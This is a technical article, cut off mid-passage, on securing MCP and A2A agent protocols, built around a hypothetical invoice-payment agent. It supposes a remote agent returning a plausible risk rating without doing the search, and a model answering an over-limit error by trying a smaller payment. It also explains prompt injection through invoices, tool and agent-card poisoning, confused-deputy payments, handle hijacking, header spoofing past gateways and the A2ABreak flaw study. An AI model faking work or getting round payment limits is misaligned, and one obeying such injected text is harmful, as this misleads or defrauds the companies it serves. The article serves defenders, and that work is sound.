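# Security and reliability of agent-to-agent and tool protocols in enterprise systems

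## What agents, tools and protocols are, and how a task passes between them

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) are open standards for connecting AI agents to other software. An agent is a language model running in a loop in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. MCP connects an agent to tools and data, such as a finance system or a document store. A2A connects it to other agents, including agents that other companies built and run. With both, a company can let an agent read and change business records and hand off part of a job to another agent.

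Daily use of agents at work rose from 14% of respondents in 2025 to 37% in April 2026, according to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), though the figures come from different surveys. An agent with permission to write records can pay the wrong supplier or pay the right one twice. The cause may be a fraudster who tricked the agent or a network connection that dropped during the payment.

### How a model calls a tool

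A language model takes in text and puts out text. It has no network connection and no login of its own. Those belong to the host, the application that runs the model and holds its connections to tools. (The model itself may sit with an outside provider or on the company's own machines.) A tool is a function that another program offers, such as looking up an order or sending a message. A call goes like this:

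1. The host gives the model the user's request and a list of available tools. Each entry holds a name, a description in ordinary language and the arguments the tool takes.
2. The model emits either a final answer or a piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in the arguments.
3. The host parses that text, checks it against whatever rules the company has set, and sends the request to the program that offers the tool.
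4. The host adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again.

The loop ends when the model returns an answer without a tool call. Because the host carries out every action, a company can put ordinary code between the model's output and the finance system to refuse any payment above a limit. The input is the weak point, because the company's instructions, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls all reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably distinguish the company's text from an outsider's.

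An MCP client is the part of the host that exchanges messages with one server, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools or data. Their messages use JSON-RPC, a convention for calling a named procedure in another program using JSON, which is a text format for labelled data. The request carries a method name, parameters and an identifier, and the reply carries the same identifier with a result or an error. In the sample request that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project published with the current version, the method is "tools/call", the tool is "search" and the only argument is the query "otters".

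### Why companies wanted shared protocols

Before MCP, a developer who wanted an assistant to read from a document store wrote a connector for that specific pair, and a second assistant needed another connector. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, said a standard was needed because every new data source required its own custom implementation.

Connecting M applications to N tools can require as many as M × N connectors. Under a common protocol, each application implements the client side once and each tool implements the server side once, for a total of M + N implementations. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), an industry guide, uses the example of 10 applications and 100 tools. Connecting them could take 1,000 integrations without a common protocol, compared with 110 implementations under one.

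M × N is the maximum number of connectors. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says "up to" that many because few companies connect every assistant to every tool. A firm with one assistant and five tools would write five connectors without MCP and six pieces of software with it. Such a firm benefits from MCP by using servers that other people have already written. MCP also leaves the meaning of a tool to its author, so two finance systems may both offer a payment tool but differ on whether the amount includes tax.

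The number of connections between agents grows with the number of pairs. Ten agents that may all hand work to one another form 45 pairs. *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), published by the Agentic AI Foundation, the nonprofit that now hosts both protocols, describes engineers in supply chain and financial services who had to write custom code for each pairing and start again with each new vendor.

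A2A is a separate standard because an agent behaves differently from a function. It runs its own loop with its own tools, may reply with a question, and may take days to finish the work. In *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues (2025) wanted agents to work together without treating one as a tool of the other. They call the agent that delegates work the client agent, and the agent that does the work the remote agent. The remote agent lists its skills in an agent card, and both agents track each piece of delegated work as an A2A task with a recorded state.

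MCP reduces the number of connectors needed, but it also reduces oversight. Li and colleagues compare it with ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI ran from 2023 to April 2024. OpenAI reviewed every plugin before listing it, and the plugin's code ran on its provider's machines. MCP requires no such review, and an MCP server may run on the user's own computer with the user's level of access.

### History and governance

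Anthropic released MCP as open source in November 2024, with ready-made servers for systems including Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and the Postgres database. According to the timeline in *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025 and Google confirmed support in its Gemini models in April.

Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 with more than 50 partner companies, and described it as a complement to MCP. A month earlier, IBM Research had launched a competing standard, the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP). Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, and ACP merged into it in August 2025 (Blair and Segal, 2025, *ACP Joins Forces with A2A*). *What is Agent Communication Protocol (ACP)?* (Besen and Gutowska) now directs ACP users to the migration instructions. The first stable version of A2A was released in March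 2026.

In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body the Linux Foundation set up for agent software (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). A2A stayed in the Linux Foundation's general portfolio until August 2026, when it moved to the same body (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026). The new foundation had 247 member organisations that month, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026).

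Because governance of these protocols is shared, no single vendor can change their direction. The MCP project has also adopted a rule that a feature must keep working for at least twelve months after its maintainers mark it for removal. Neither arrangement guarantees that any particular server or agent using the protocols is trustworthy.

### How widely companies use them

*The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* gives the largest published number, about 656 million downloads in the 30 days to mid-November 2026, by adding the public counters for the Python and TypeScript development kits. Each fetch of the code counts as a download. Automated build systems may fetch a new copy every time they run, so a single busy project can account for thousands of downloads, while a server that has run unchanged for a year adds none. Downloads therefore follow activity only loosely. In the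 guide's monthly series, downloads of the Python kit fell from 330 million in August to 230 million in September, while new listings in the official server registry rose from 6,516 to 11,845.

That registry held 64,935 servers on 15 November 2026, up from close to 2,000 a year before. These figures count published servers, whether or not anyone uses them. The registry also misses much of the use, because companies write servers for their own systems and keep them private. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, reports that internal servers see far more use than public ones. A conference account from the Agentic AI Foundation describes teams that connect MCP to Salesforce, Jira and internal wikis behind company firewalls every day.

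Counts of actual calls would be better evidence, and a few exist. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that tool calls over MCP from ChatGPT users in August 2026 were 98 times their January level. Without the January count, this figure is hard to interpret, because the multiple could be large simply because few calls were made in January. One user request also often produces several calls.

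The nearest thing to a count of deployments is a December 2025 survey of 300 senior technical leaders at large firms. Stacklok's *State of Model Context Protocol in Software 2026* (2026) reports that 12% of them had MCP servers in broad production use and another 29% in limited production use. Broad use was 19% among software firms, and Stacklok's *State of Model Context Protocol in Retail 2026* reports 14% in retail and 3% in financial services. These figures were probably too high for large companies as a whole at the time, because Stacklok sells an MCP platform and every respondent already had at least a basic understanding of the protocol. The figures are also a year old, and monthly downloads of the TypeScript kit have grown more than sevenfold since. Among the software firms, 64% named security as an obstacle to adoption, more than named any other obstacle.

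The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counts organisations that support the A2A standard, but they don't necessarily run it. Some do, including Huawei, which uses A2A between Celia, the assistant in its operating system, and agents inside individual apps.

### One invoice, step by step

A hypothetical manufacturer of industrial pumps runs an accounts-payable agent. A supplier of steel castings emails an invoice for $48,200 against purchase order 7731. The agent has to confirm that the order exists, check the supplier and record the payment.

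The host first passes the email and its attachment into the model's input, which also contains the company's own instructions. The supplier has no authority over the agent, but the model still reads the supplier's text. An attacker could hide a line in the invoice telling the agent to use a different bank account. This is indirect prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material an agent reads and the model follows them. Some suppliers send a link instead of an attachment, so one of the company's servers has to fetch an address that an outsider chose. This can allow server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server send requests to addresses it should not contact, often machines inside the company network that the attacker cannot reach directly.

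Next the model issues a call to the order-lookup tool with the number 7731. The MCP client sends the request to the finance system's MCP server with a bearer token, a credential that gives access to whoever presents it. The server can check that the token is valid, but the token doesn't show why the agent made the call. The model also relies on the server, because it picked the tool based on a description that the server supplied. A malicious server can put instructions to the model in that description or in other metadata, an attack called tool poisoning. The finance server belongs to the company, but the same host may also be connected to an outsider's currency converter, and the model reads that tool's description too.

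The order matches the invoice, but the supplier is fairly new, so the agent sends an A2A task to a supplier-risk agent run by an outside credit-information firm. The task carries the supplier's name, registration number and invoice amount outside the company. The remote agent uses its own model and sources, which the manufacturer cannot inspect, and it may pass part of the work to another agent, forming a delegation chain. Some minutes later it returns a rating of "low risk" with two sentences of explanation. The manufacturer is relying on a judgement it cannot check, and the explanation enters the input of the manufacturer's own model, just as the invoice did.

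Finally the model emits a call to create a payment record with the supplier, the amount, the bank account and the due date. That night the finance system will pay whatever the record holds. If the hidden line in the invoice had worked, the finance server would have received a valid request containing the wrong account number from a known agent. The supplier has no right to write in the finance system, but the agent does. The agent would have been a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into acting for them. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a lower-level case of the same pattern, in which a malicious client exploits an intermediary server to obtain authorization codes without the user's consent.

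The last step can also fail without anyone being at fault. The server may write the record and then lose the connection before its reply arrives. The host gets only a timeout, so it sends the request again. If the request adds a payment, the retry can add a second one, because adding a payment is not idempotent. An operation is idempotent if carrying it out twice has the same effect as carrying it out once. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique value that the host sends with the write and repeats on every retry, so that the server can recognise the second request and return the first result.

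### Failures with and without an attacker

The changed bank account is a security failure because someone caused it deliberately, while the duplicate payment is a reliability failure because it was an accident. Tests on ordinary invoices predict reliability failures better than security failures. If the manufacturer runs a thousand ordinary invoices through the agent and it misreads four amounts, the company has a fair estimate of next month's error rate, provided next month's invoices are similar. That rate gives little warning of an attack, because an attacker looks for the one invoice that works and sends that one.

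Some faults can be either security or reliability problems. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) studies wrong-provider tool execution, in which a host connected to several MCP servers sends a call to the wrong one. The paper traces the risk to the fact that MCP does not require a check tying each tool to the identity of the server that provides it.

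At the pump manufacturer this could happen by accident. A technician connects a test copy of the finance system, the copy offers a payment tool under the same name as the live one, and the host picks the copy. The agent reports the invoice as settled, but the supplier never gets its money. An attacker could cause the same fault by getting the company to connect a server that offers a tool under that name, and would then receive the payment details. In both cases the log contains a well-formed call and a normal reply. A host can prevent both by tying each tool name to one known server and refusing the call when two servers offer a tool under the same name. Without this rule, staff who find the misdirected call still have to work out whether it was an accident or an attack, because disconnecting the test copy ends the accident, but an attacker can come back under another name.

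## How an agent calls a tool through MCP

The purchase-order lookup in the invoice example is a single MCP call. Its format comes from the protocol's current revision, 2026-07-28. In earlier revisions, a client and server opened a session, a lasting relationship between the two, and later messages depended on it. Now each request carries everything the server needs to interpret it. This makes servers easier to run, but it leaves several security checks to server developers.

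### Host, client and server

The host at the pump manufacturer uses the company's finance server and a third-party currency converter, and it runs a separate MCP client for each. In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), each client connects to exactly one server, and only the host holds the full conversation. The converter receives only an amount and two currency codes, not the invoice or the finance server's replies.

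The connections are separate, but the model reads the results from both servers. If a hidden instruction in an invoice leads the model to include a supplier's bank details in a call to the converter, the client will send them unless the host inspects the arguments first.

A client can reach a server locally or over a network. The local method uses standard input and output (stdio), the text channels an operating system gives every program. The client starts the server as a program on the same machine and exchanges messages with it, one per line, as Model Context Protocol describes. Whoever controls the start command can therefore choose which program runs.

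MCP's remote method, *Streamable HTTP*, sends messages over HTTP. The server has one web address, and the client sends each message there as a separate request. The server replies with either a single JSON object or a stream that carries progress reports before the result. If the stream breaks, the client cannot resume it.

An HTTP server can also run on an employee's laptop, where websites the employee visits can attack it. In an attack called DNS rebinding, a website changes the network address for its domain name to that of the visitor's machine, so the visitor's browser sends the site's requests to the local server. Servers must check the Origin header, which identifies the site a request came from. Local servers should also accept connections only from the same machine.

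### Finding and calling a tool

A client may begin with a server/discover request, which every server must answer. The reply gives the server's name and the protocol versions and features it supports, and may include advice to the model on using the server. Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) warns that the name is self-reported and that the protocol does not verify it. The host therefore has to rely on the server's address and security certificate to tell the live finance system from a copy.

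The next request, tools/list, returns the available tools. Each entry includes an input schema, which defines the tool's arguments and their types in a form software can check. Tools on different servers may share a name, so MCP recommends that a host with several servers add a prefix to each tool name. The host should choose the prefix itself, because two servers may report the same name for themselves.

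The list of tools may depend on the caller's permissions. An accounts clerk's agent might receive only lookup tools, while a manager's agent also receives a tool for approving payments. The list must not change as a side effect of earlier calls, although the previous MCP revision allowed this.

To look up order 7731, the client sends the request below with the method tools/call. The notes after the double slashes are for the reader, since JSON does not allow comments.

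```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: finance.example
Authorization: Bearer TOKEN
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: get_purchase_order
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 41,                            // the reply repeats this number
  "method": "tools/call",              // same as the Mcp-Method header
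  "params": {
    "name": "get_purchase_order",      // same as the Mcp-Name header
    "arguments": { "po_number": "7731" },   // written by the model
    "_meta": {                         // sent with every request
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
        { "name": "payables-host", "version": "3.2" },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities":
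        { "elicitation": {} }          // can put questions to a user
    }
  }
}
```

The finance server replies:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 41,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",          // no further input needed
    "isError": false,
    "structuredContent": {             // for software to check
      "po_number": "7731", "supplier_id": "S-2208",
      "total": 48200, "currency": "USD", "status": "open"
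    },
    "content": [                       // the same data as text
      { "type": "text",
        "text": "{\"po_number\":\"7731\",\"supplier_id\":\"S-2208\",\"total\":48200,\"currency\":\"USD\",\"status\":\"open\"}" }
    ]
  }
}
```

The model supplied only the tool name and the order number, and the host added the rest, including the bearer token. The revision also tightened the rules for obtaining such tokens. A tool can publish an output schema, which lets the host check that the total is a number before the model reads it.

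If order 7731 does not exist, the server returns an ordinary result with "isError" set to true and a short explanation. The host should pass this to the model, which may correct a misread digit and try again. A request for an unknown tool instead produces a JSON-RPC error, which the model is less likely to be able to fix. Retrying is less desirable with a payment tool, because the model may respond to an over-limit error by trying a smaller amount.

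### Tool annotations

A tool's entry may also carry annotations, which describe how the tool behaves. Four of them are yes-or-no hints, and Model Context Protocol (2026) gives their defaults:

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify anything | false |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy existing data, and not only add to it | true |
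| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | false |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside systems or content | true |

A host should treat a tool with no annotations as potentially harmful. Many servers omit annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults for missing ones.

Hosts mostly use the hints to decide when to ask a person for confirmation. A tool that creates a payment record adds data without destroying any, so an honest author would set destructiveHint to false, as the project advises for additive operations. A host that asks for confirmation only before destructive calls would then let the agent schedule a $48,200 payment without asking anyone. The manufacturer therefore needs its own rule for payment tools.

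A company also cannot rely on hints from a server it does not already trust. The server's author writes them, and no part of the protocol checks them against the code. A malicious server can set readOnlyHint to true on a tool that deletes files. During the original review, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it could not trust, and another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The project kept the hints, told clients to distrust them by default, and left each client to decide how much weight to give them.

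The manufacturer can reasonably use hints from its own finance server, whose code its staff can read, to decide which calls need approval, but it cannot reasonably use the currency converter's hints this way. To guarantee that the converter does not send data elsewhere, the manufacturer needs network controls or a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach.

### Why the project removed sessions

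Before July 2026, a client opened its connection with an "initialize" exchange. The server could then issue a session identifier, which the client had to include in every later request. This was awkward for busy services, which run many copies of a server behind a load balancer that spreads requests among them. Either the balancer had to send all of a client's requests to the same copy, or the copies had to share session data. Each request now carries its own protocol version and client capabilities, so any copy can answer it.

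Clients also never used sessions consistently. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions, reported that ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call. Most desktop applications kept one session for as long as they ran, and web clients typically opened one per page load. If a finance server stored a half-finished batch of payments in the session, the batch would be lost before ChatGPT's next call, while in most desktop applications every conversation would share it. The Agentic AI Foundation describes this sharing as a hazard because instructions from one conversation can influence another.

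A session also gave each client exactly one of each kind of item the server stored. In Alexander's example, a group of agents shopping for one order needs a shared basket but separate browsers, and neither a common session nor separate sessions can provide both.

To estimate how much the change would break, Alexander drew a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP servers and had a language model classify their code. In 90.0% of them, the application did not refer to the session identifier. Another 2.5% stored application data under it, and 0.5% tied login data to it. The sample did not include companies' internal servers, so these proportions may not hold for them.

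### Handles for stored state

A server that needs to remember something between calls now issues a handle, a string that identifies the stored state. The agent passes it back in later calls. At the pump manufacturer, a create_batch tool might return the handle "bat_7f3a91". The agent includes that string whenever it adds a payment, and the server looks up the batch in a database shared by all copies of the server. MCP has no special field for handles, so the agent sends the string as an ordinary argument. The model has to copy the string correctly, and the host has to keep it when shortening a long conversation. If the handle is lost, the batch remains in the database but the agent can no longer refer to it.

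Handles appear in chat logs and in messages between agents, so people other than the owner will see them. Using a handle that belongs to someone else is called handle hijacking. If the finance server checks only that batch bat_7f3a91 exists, any employee who can reach the server and finds the string in a shared log can add a payment to the batch. The server must check on every call that the caller has a right to that batch. A server without logins cannot make this check, so anyone who obtains the handle can use it. For such servers, Alexander recommends handles that expire and have at least 128 random bits, so that nobody can guess them.

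The check depends on how well the server can tell callers apart. If one agent account processes invoices for the whole company, every batch belongs to that account. A hidden instruction could then make the model add a payment to the wrong batch, and the server would accept the payment. To catch this, the server needs to know which employee or job the agent is working for.

### Questions in the middle of a call

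Sometimes a server needs more information before it can finish. The finance server might find that the castings supplier changed its bank account last week and ask for confirmation before recording the payment. In earlier revisions the server sent its own request to the client while the first call stayed open, as Körbächer (2026) explains in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*. The current revision splits the exchange into separate requests:

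1. The client calls the payment tool.
2. The server ends that call with the result type "input_required". It includes its question and, if it wishes, a string called requestState that records its progress.
3. The host gets an answer.
4. The client repeats the original call under a new number, with the answer and the unchanged requestState.

Any copy of the server can handle the repeated call. However, the answer may not have come from a person. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* allows the client to gather the information from the user or from other sources, so a badly built host could let the model confirm its own payment.

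The requestState string creates another risk because the client holds it between the two calls and can change it. In a sample that Model Context Protocol (2026) published with the release candidate, a server asks whether to delete three files. Its requestState contains a step number and the three file names, encoded in plain Base64, which anyone can decode. If a real server trusted such a string, a client could show the user one list of files and send back another.

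Servers must therefore treat the returned string as if an attacker had written it. If the string affects access or business decisions, the server has to attach a code computed with a secret key and reject any returned string whose code does not match. Model Context Protocol's *request_state* documents a component for this in the official Python development kit.

An attacker can also reuse a valid string without changing it. To limit this, the server should put the caller's identity, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request in the protected string, and check all three when the string comes back. The same caller could still send the same confirmed payment twice before the string expires. Where that matters, the server has to keep a record of the strings it has already accepted.

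### Long jobs

Some tool calls, such as matching a month of invoices against purchase orders, may take longer than a client can reasonably keep a request open. MCP's optional Tasks extension lets the server answer a tool call with a task handle instead of a result. The client then checks progress with tasks/get, supplies any missing information with tasks/update, and can stop the job with tasks/cancel. If the client has declared support for the extension, the server decides which calls to run this way. An MCP task is a slow tool call and is separate from an A2A task.

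An earlier, experimental version also had a tasks/list request. The project removed it because, without sessions, a server could not safely limit the list to the tasks each client should see. A task handle needs the same ownership check as a batch handle, since someone who obtains it might otherwise read the results or cancel the job.

### Routing headers

A company can place a gateway, a service that checks, routes and logs each request, between its agents and its tools. The Mcp-Method and Mcp-Name headers identify the requested operation and tool, so the gateway doesn't have to parse the body. During an audit, for example, the manufacturer could allow calls to get_purchase_order and block calls to create_payment.

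A malicious client could get around this by naming get_purchase_order in the header and create_payment in the body. The gateway would approve the lookup, and the server would create the payment. The server must therefore compare the headers with the body and reject the request with error code -32020 if they differ.

Earlier revisions did not require this comparison. A client could declare an old version and send false headers that no server checks, so a gateway that relies on headers should refuse requests in older versions. The Agentic AI Foundation urges operators to add this rule at once. The rule would also block some honest clients, because the official TypeScript client still uses the 2025 protocol by default, according to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*. The manufacturer would have to update those clients first, or have the gateway read the body of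 every older request.

A server can also ask clients to copy chosen arguments into headers. This works for text, whole numbers and true-or-false values, but not for decimal numbers or items inside a list. A gateway could enforce a payment limit from the header if the tool takes one amount in whole cents, but it has to read the body if the tool takes a list of payments. Servers should not mark passwords or personal data for copying, because every device that handles the request can read its headers.

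### Cached tool lists

Tool lists rarely change, so fetching one before every job wastes time. Each list now carries two fields that McCaffrey (2026) proposed in *TTL for List Results*. The ttlMs field gives how long, in milliseconds, a client may treat the list as fresh. The cacheScope field is "public" if a gateway may give its stored copy to any user, and "private" if only the original user may receive it.

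A server should never mark a tool list as public if the list depends on the caller. If the finance server marks a manager's list as public, the gateway may give it to a clerk's agent, revealing tools that the clerk should not know about. The clerk still cannot use them if the server checks permissions on every call. If the server instead marks the clerk's shorter list as public, the manager's agent may receive that list and fail to find the approval tool. Model Context Protocol cautions that a public result may pass between users with different access tokens, so requiring a login does not prevent either mistake.

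McCaffrey's proposal is inconsistent about lists that lack the second field. A comment in its data definition makes "public" the default, but its compatibility section requires the field because no default would be safe. A gateway should treat such a list as private. The Python kit avoids the problem on the server side by sending "private" and a lifetime of zero unless the developer changes them, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*.

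### Web pages inside the host

The MCP Apps extension lets a server supply an interactive HTML page, such as a table of proposed payments with a button to approve them. The host displays the page in a sandboxed iframe, which isolates it from the rest of the application. Tools declare their page templates in advance so the host can review them. Each user action on the page reaches the host as a JSON-RPC message and goes through the same consent and logging steps as a call from the agent.

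The host's developer has to set up the isolation correctly, because code that escaped the frame might read the conversation or press the host's own approval button. Even with correct isolation, a malicious page could display a payment of $4,820 while requesting one of $48,200, so the host should show the actual arguments in its own window before it asks for approval.

### The dispute over who does the checking

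Backslash Security, which sells security products, argues that handle hijacking has replaced session hijacking and that the revision leaves validation to individual developers. It says the protocol validated sessions centrally and tied each one to a user or connection, while handles have no built-in link to anyone. It adds that the model can see handles, which exposes them to manipulation through prompts.

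This comparison makes the old sessions look better than they were. Alexander points out that the official Python kit accepted a session identifier without checking that it came from the user who had opened the session, so anyone with a valid login and a leaked identifier could take the session over. Alexander compares a handle to the identifier in a Google Docs link, which many people may see but only those with permission can use to open the document. The maintainers also see an advantage in the model having access to handles, because a handle stays in the saved conversation after a restart and an agent can pass it to another agent.

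Backslash is right that developers now have more to do, and software libraries can do only part of the work. The Python kit can protect requestState and mark lists as private because the protocol gives both a fixed place. But it cannot check who owns a handle, because nothing in the message distinguishes a batch handle from an order number, and only the server's author knows which arguments are handles. The manufacturer can test the ownership check by calling each tool that accepts handles, using one user's handle and another user's token, and confirming that the server refuses.

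## How one agent delegates work to another through A2A

In the supplier-risk check from the invoice example, the accounts-payable agent is the client agent and the credit-information firm's agent is the remote agent. Both follow version 1.0 of A2A, as defined in the A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) divides an exchange into six stages: discovery, authentication, initiation, execution, interruption and termination. Many tasks finish without an interruption, while others go through several.

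### Discovery and authentication

The client agent first needs the remote agent's card. It can fetch the card from a fixed path on the firm's domain, /.well-known/agent-card.json, or find it in a catalogue. An administrator can also enter the card's address by hand. A shortened card for the supplier-risk agent might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "Supplier Risk Agent",
  "description": "Rates the financial risk of suppliers",
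  "version": "2.1.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [             // where to send requests
    { "url": "https://agents.credit.example/a2a",
      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC", "protocolVersion": "1.0" }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true, "pushNotifications": true },
  "securitySchemes": {                 // how to log in
    "token": { "httpAuthSecurityScheme": { "scheme": "Bearer" } }
  },
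  "skills": [
    { "id": "supplier-risk", "name": "Supplier risk rating",
      "description": "Checks company registers and payment history",
      "tags": ["credit", "suppliers"] }
  ]
}
```

The card lists the login method but contains no credential. The manufacturer obtains a token separately, for instance when it signs a contract with the credit firm, and the client agent sends the token with every request. The remote agent must check the token each time.

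### Initiation

The client agent starts the work with a SendMessage request:

```
POST /a2a HTTP/1.1
Host: agents.credit.example
Authorization: Bearer TOKEN
A2A-Version: 1.0
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "SendMessage",
  "params": {
    "message": {
      "messageId": "m-5510",           // chosen by the client agent
      "role": "ROLE_USER",             // from client to remote agent
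      "parts": [
        { "text": "Rate the financial risk of this supplier." },
        { "data": { "name": "Harrow Castings",
                    "registration": "04417208",
                    "invoice_usd": 48200 } }
      ]
    },
    "configuration": { "returnImmediately": true }
  }
}
```

The remote agent may answer a simple question with a single message. For longer work it creates an A2A task and returns its details:

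```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "task": {
      "id": "t-9034",                  // this piece of work
      "contextId": "c-2217",           // the conversation it belongs to
      "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_SUBMITTED" }
    }
  }
}
```

A context groups related tasks. If the manufacturer later asks about a second supplier under context c-2217, the remote agent can draw on the first conversation.

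Omitting the A2A-Version header can cause trouble because the remote agent must then treat the request as version 0.3, which uses a different message format. The A2A specification is also inconsistent about when the remote agent should reply. Its description of SendMessage requires an immediate reply, but under its table of settings, the remote agent waits by default until the task ends or pauses. The calling agent can avoid this ambiguity by setting returnImmediately explicitly.

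### Execution, interruption and termination

Each task has one recorded state at a time. The protocol defines eight states and a ninth value, TASK_STATE_UNSPECIFIED, which means that the state is unknown. In messages, the names all begin with TASK_STATE_.

| State | Type | Example from the supplier-risk check |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | Active | The remote agent has acknowledged the request |
| Working | Active | It is searching company registers |
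| Input required | Interrupted | The registration number matches companies in two countries, and it asks which one to check |
| Auth required | Interrupted | One register charges for its report, and the manufacturer has to authorise access |
| Completed | Terminal | The rating is ready |
| Failed | Terminal | The register was offline and the check ended with an error |
| Canceled | Terminal | The manufacturer withdrew the request |
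| Rejected | Terminal | The firm does not cover the supplier's country |

The client agent can follow the task by polling, or calling GetTask at intervals. Polling is simple and works behind a strict firewall, but the client agent detects each change only at its next call. The remote agent can also stream updates over an open connection. If the connection breaks, the client agent can resubscribe and receive the task's current state, but it may have missed messages. The remote agent should therefore return its rating as an artifact, A2A's term for a task's output, which the client agent can fetch later.

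Push notifications suit checks that take hours. The manufacturer gives the remote agent a webhook, a web address where the agent posts updates. The same update may arrive twice, and an outsider who finds the address could post a false one, so the manufacturer has to check the credential and task number on each update. A client could also supply an address inside the credit firm's own network, causing the remote agent to send requests there, which is a form of server-side request forgery (SSRF). The specification recommends that remote agents refuse private addresses to prevent this.

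When the remote agent asks which country to check, the client agent replies with a new message carrying the same task number, and work resumes. If the remote agent needs authorisation, it has to explain what it needs, and should receive the credential through a separate secure channel. It may then resume without telling the client agent, so the client agent should keep polling or hold a stream open. If the client agent is itself working for another agent, it can put its own task into the "auth required" state and pass the request up the delegation chain.

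A task that has reached a terminal state cannot resume, so a follow-up question needs a new task, usually in the same context. Cancellation may fail if the remote agent has already finished or cannot stop at that point.

### What the client agent cannot see

A2A assumes opaque execution: agents cooperate without revealing their reasoning, memory or tools. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the caller gets a card, a task number and the states the task passes through. This protects trade secrets. The credit firm, for example, sells its scoring method and would have little reason to offer an agent that exposed the method to every customer.

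The same design prevents the manufacturer from verifying the work. The manufacturer receives "completed" and "low risk" whether the remote agent searched three registers or its model wrote a plausible answer without searching any. The manufacturer also cannot see whether the firm stores the invoice amount or passes it to a subcontractor.

The manufacturer can check some of the results by asking for the register entries behind each rating and looking up a few itself, or by submitting suppliers whose finances it already knows. Neither test shows what happens to the data it sends. To protect that data, the manufacturer relies on its contract and on sending less. For example, a risk rating may not need the invoice amount.

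### What a signed agent card proves

AG2's *Card Signing*, documentation for an agent development framework, explains that an attacker who replaces a card on its way to the client agent can redirect tasks to another machine or remove the login requirement. To prevent this, a publisher can put the card's JSON into a standard form, so that spacing and field order make no difference, and sign it with a private key. The client agent puts the card it receives into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. Signing is optional, and the specification recommends but does not require that clients verify a signature before trusting a card.

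A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key published the card and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the key belongs to the credit firm. The signature may include a web address for fetching the public key, so an attacker can sign a false card and link to their own key. The client agent therefore needs a list of keys or issuers it trusts. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a guide from a gateway vendor, also advises companies to decide in advance what happens when a key is revoked.

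The signature also does not prove that the skills are real. The credit firm writes its own skill descriptions and can sign a false one. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) demonstrates that instructions hidden in a card can steer the client agent when its host places the card's text directly in the model's input. This attack is the A2A counterpart of tool poisoning, and a signature does not stop it if the attacker is the card's publisher.

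### How A2ABreak searched for flaws

Lotfi and colleagues, at Purdue University and the University of Texas at Dallas, looked for attacks that remain possible when every party follows all of the specification's requirements and recommendations and turns on every optional safeguard, including card signing. They assumed an attacker who has a valid login and sends only valid messages.

The A2ABreak system used language models to turn the A2A specification into 929 structured statements, and checked each against the original text. It then built a state machine from the 283 statements that described states or the steps between them. The state machine mapped every condition an exchange can be in and every event that moves it to another, with 37 states and 76 transitions in total. A model then searched this map for missing checks and tried to refute each flaw it had found. People reviewed the work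 between stages.

Five searches produced 17 candidate flaws. The automated check rejected one. Three of the paper's authors reviewed the other 16 and found one duplicate and four attacks that existing rules prevent. That left 11 confirmed flaws among 15 distinct candidates, a precision of 73.3%. For comparison, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification without the map, and it proposed nine attacks, all of which failed the same checks.

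The paper also reports an F1 score of 84.6%. F1 combines precision (P) with recall (R), the share of real flaws that a method finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With a precision of 73.3%, the F1 score is 84.6% only if recall is 100%, meaning that A2ABreak missed no flaws. The study could not establish this without an independent list of A2A's flaws. In a separate test on 14 other protocols, the method recovered 104 of 108 known states but only 210 of 297 known transitions. A2A may well have more than eleven flaws, because a transition missing from the A2A map could hide one.

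### Context injection between clients

A context number can let one customer into another's conversation. Suppose a rival pump maker also uses the credit firm and finds the manufacturer's context number, c-2217, in a leaked log. The attack has three steps:

1. The rival logs in with its own valid account.
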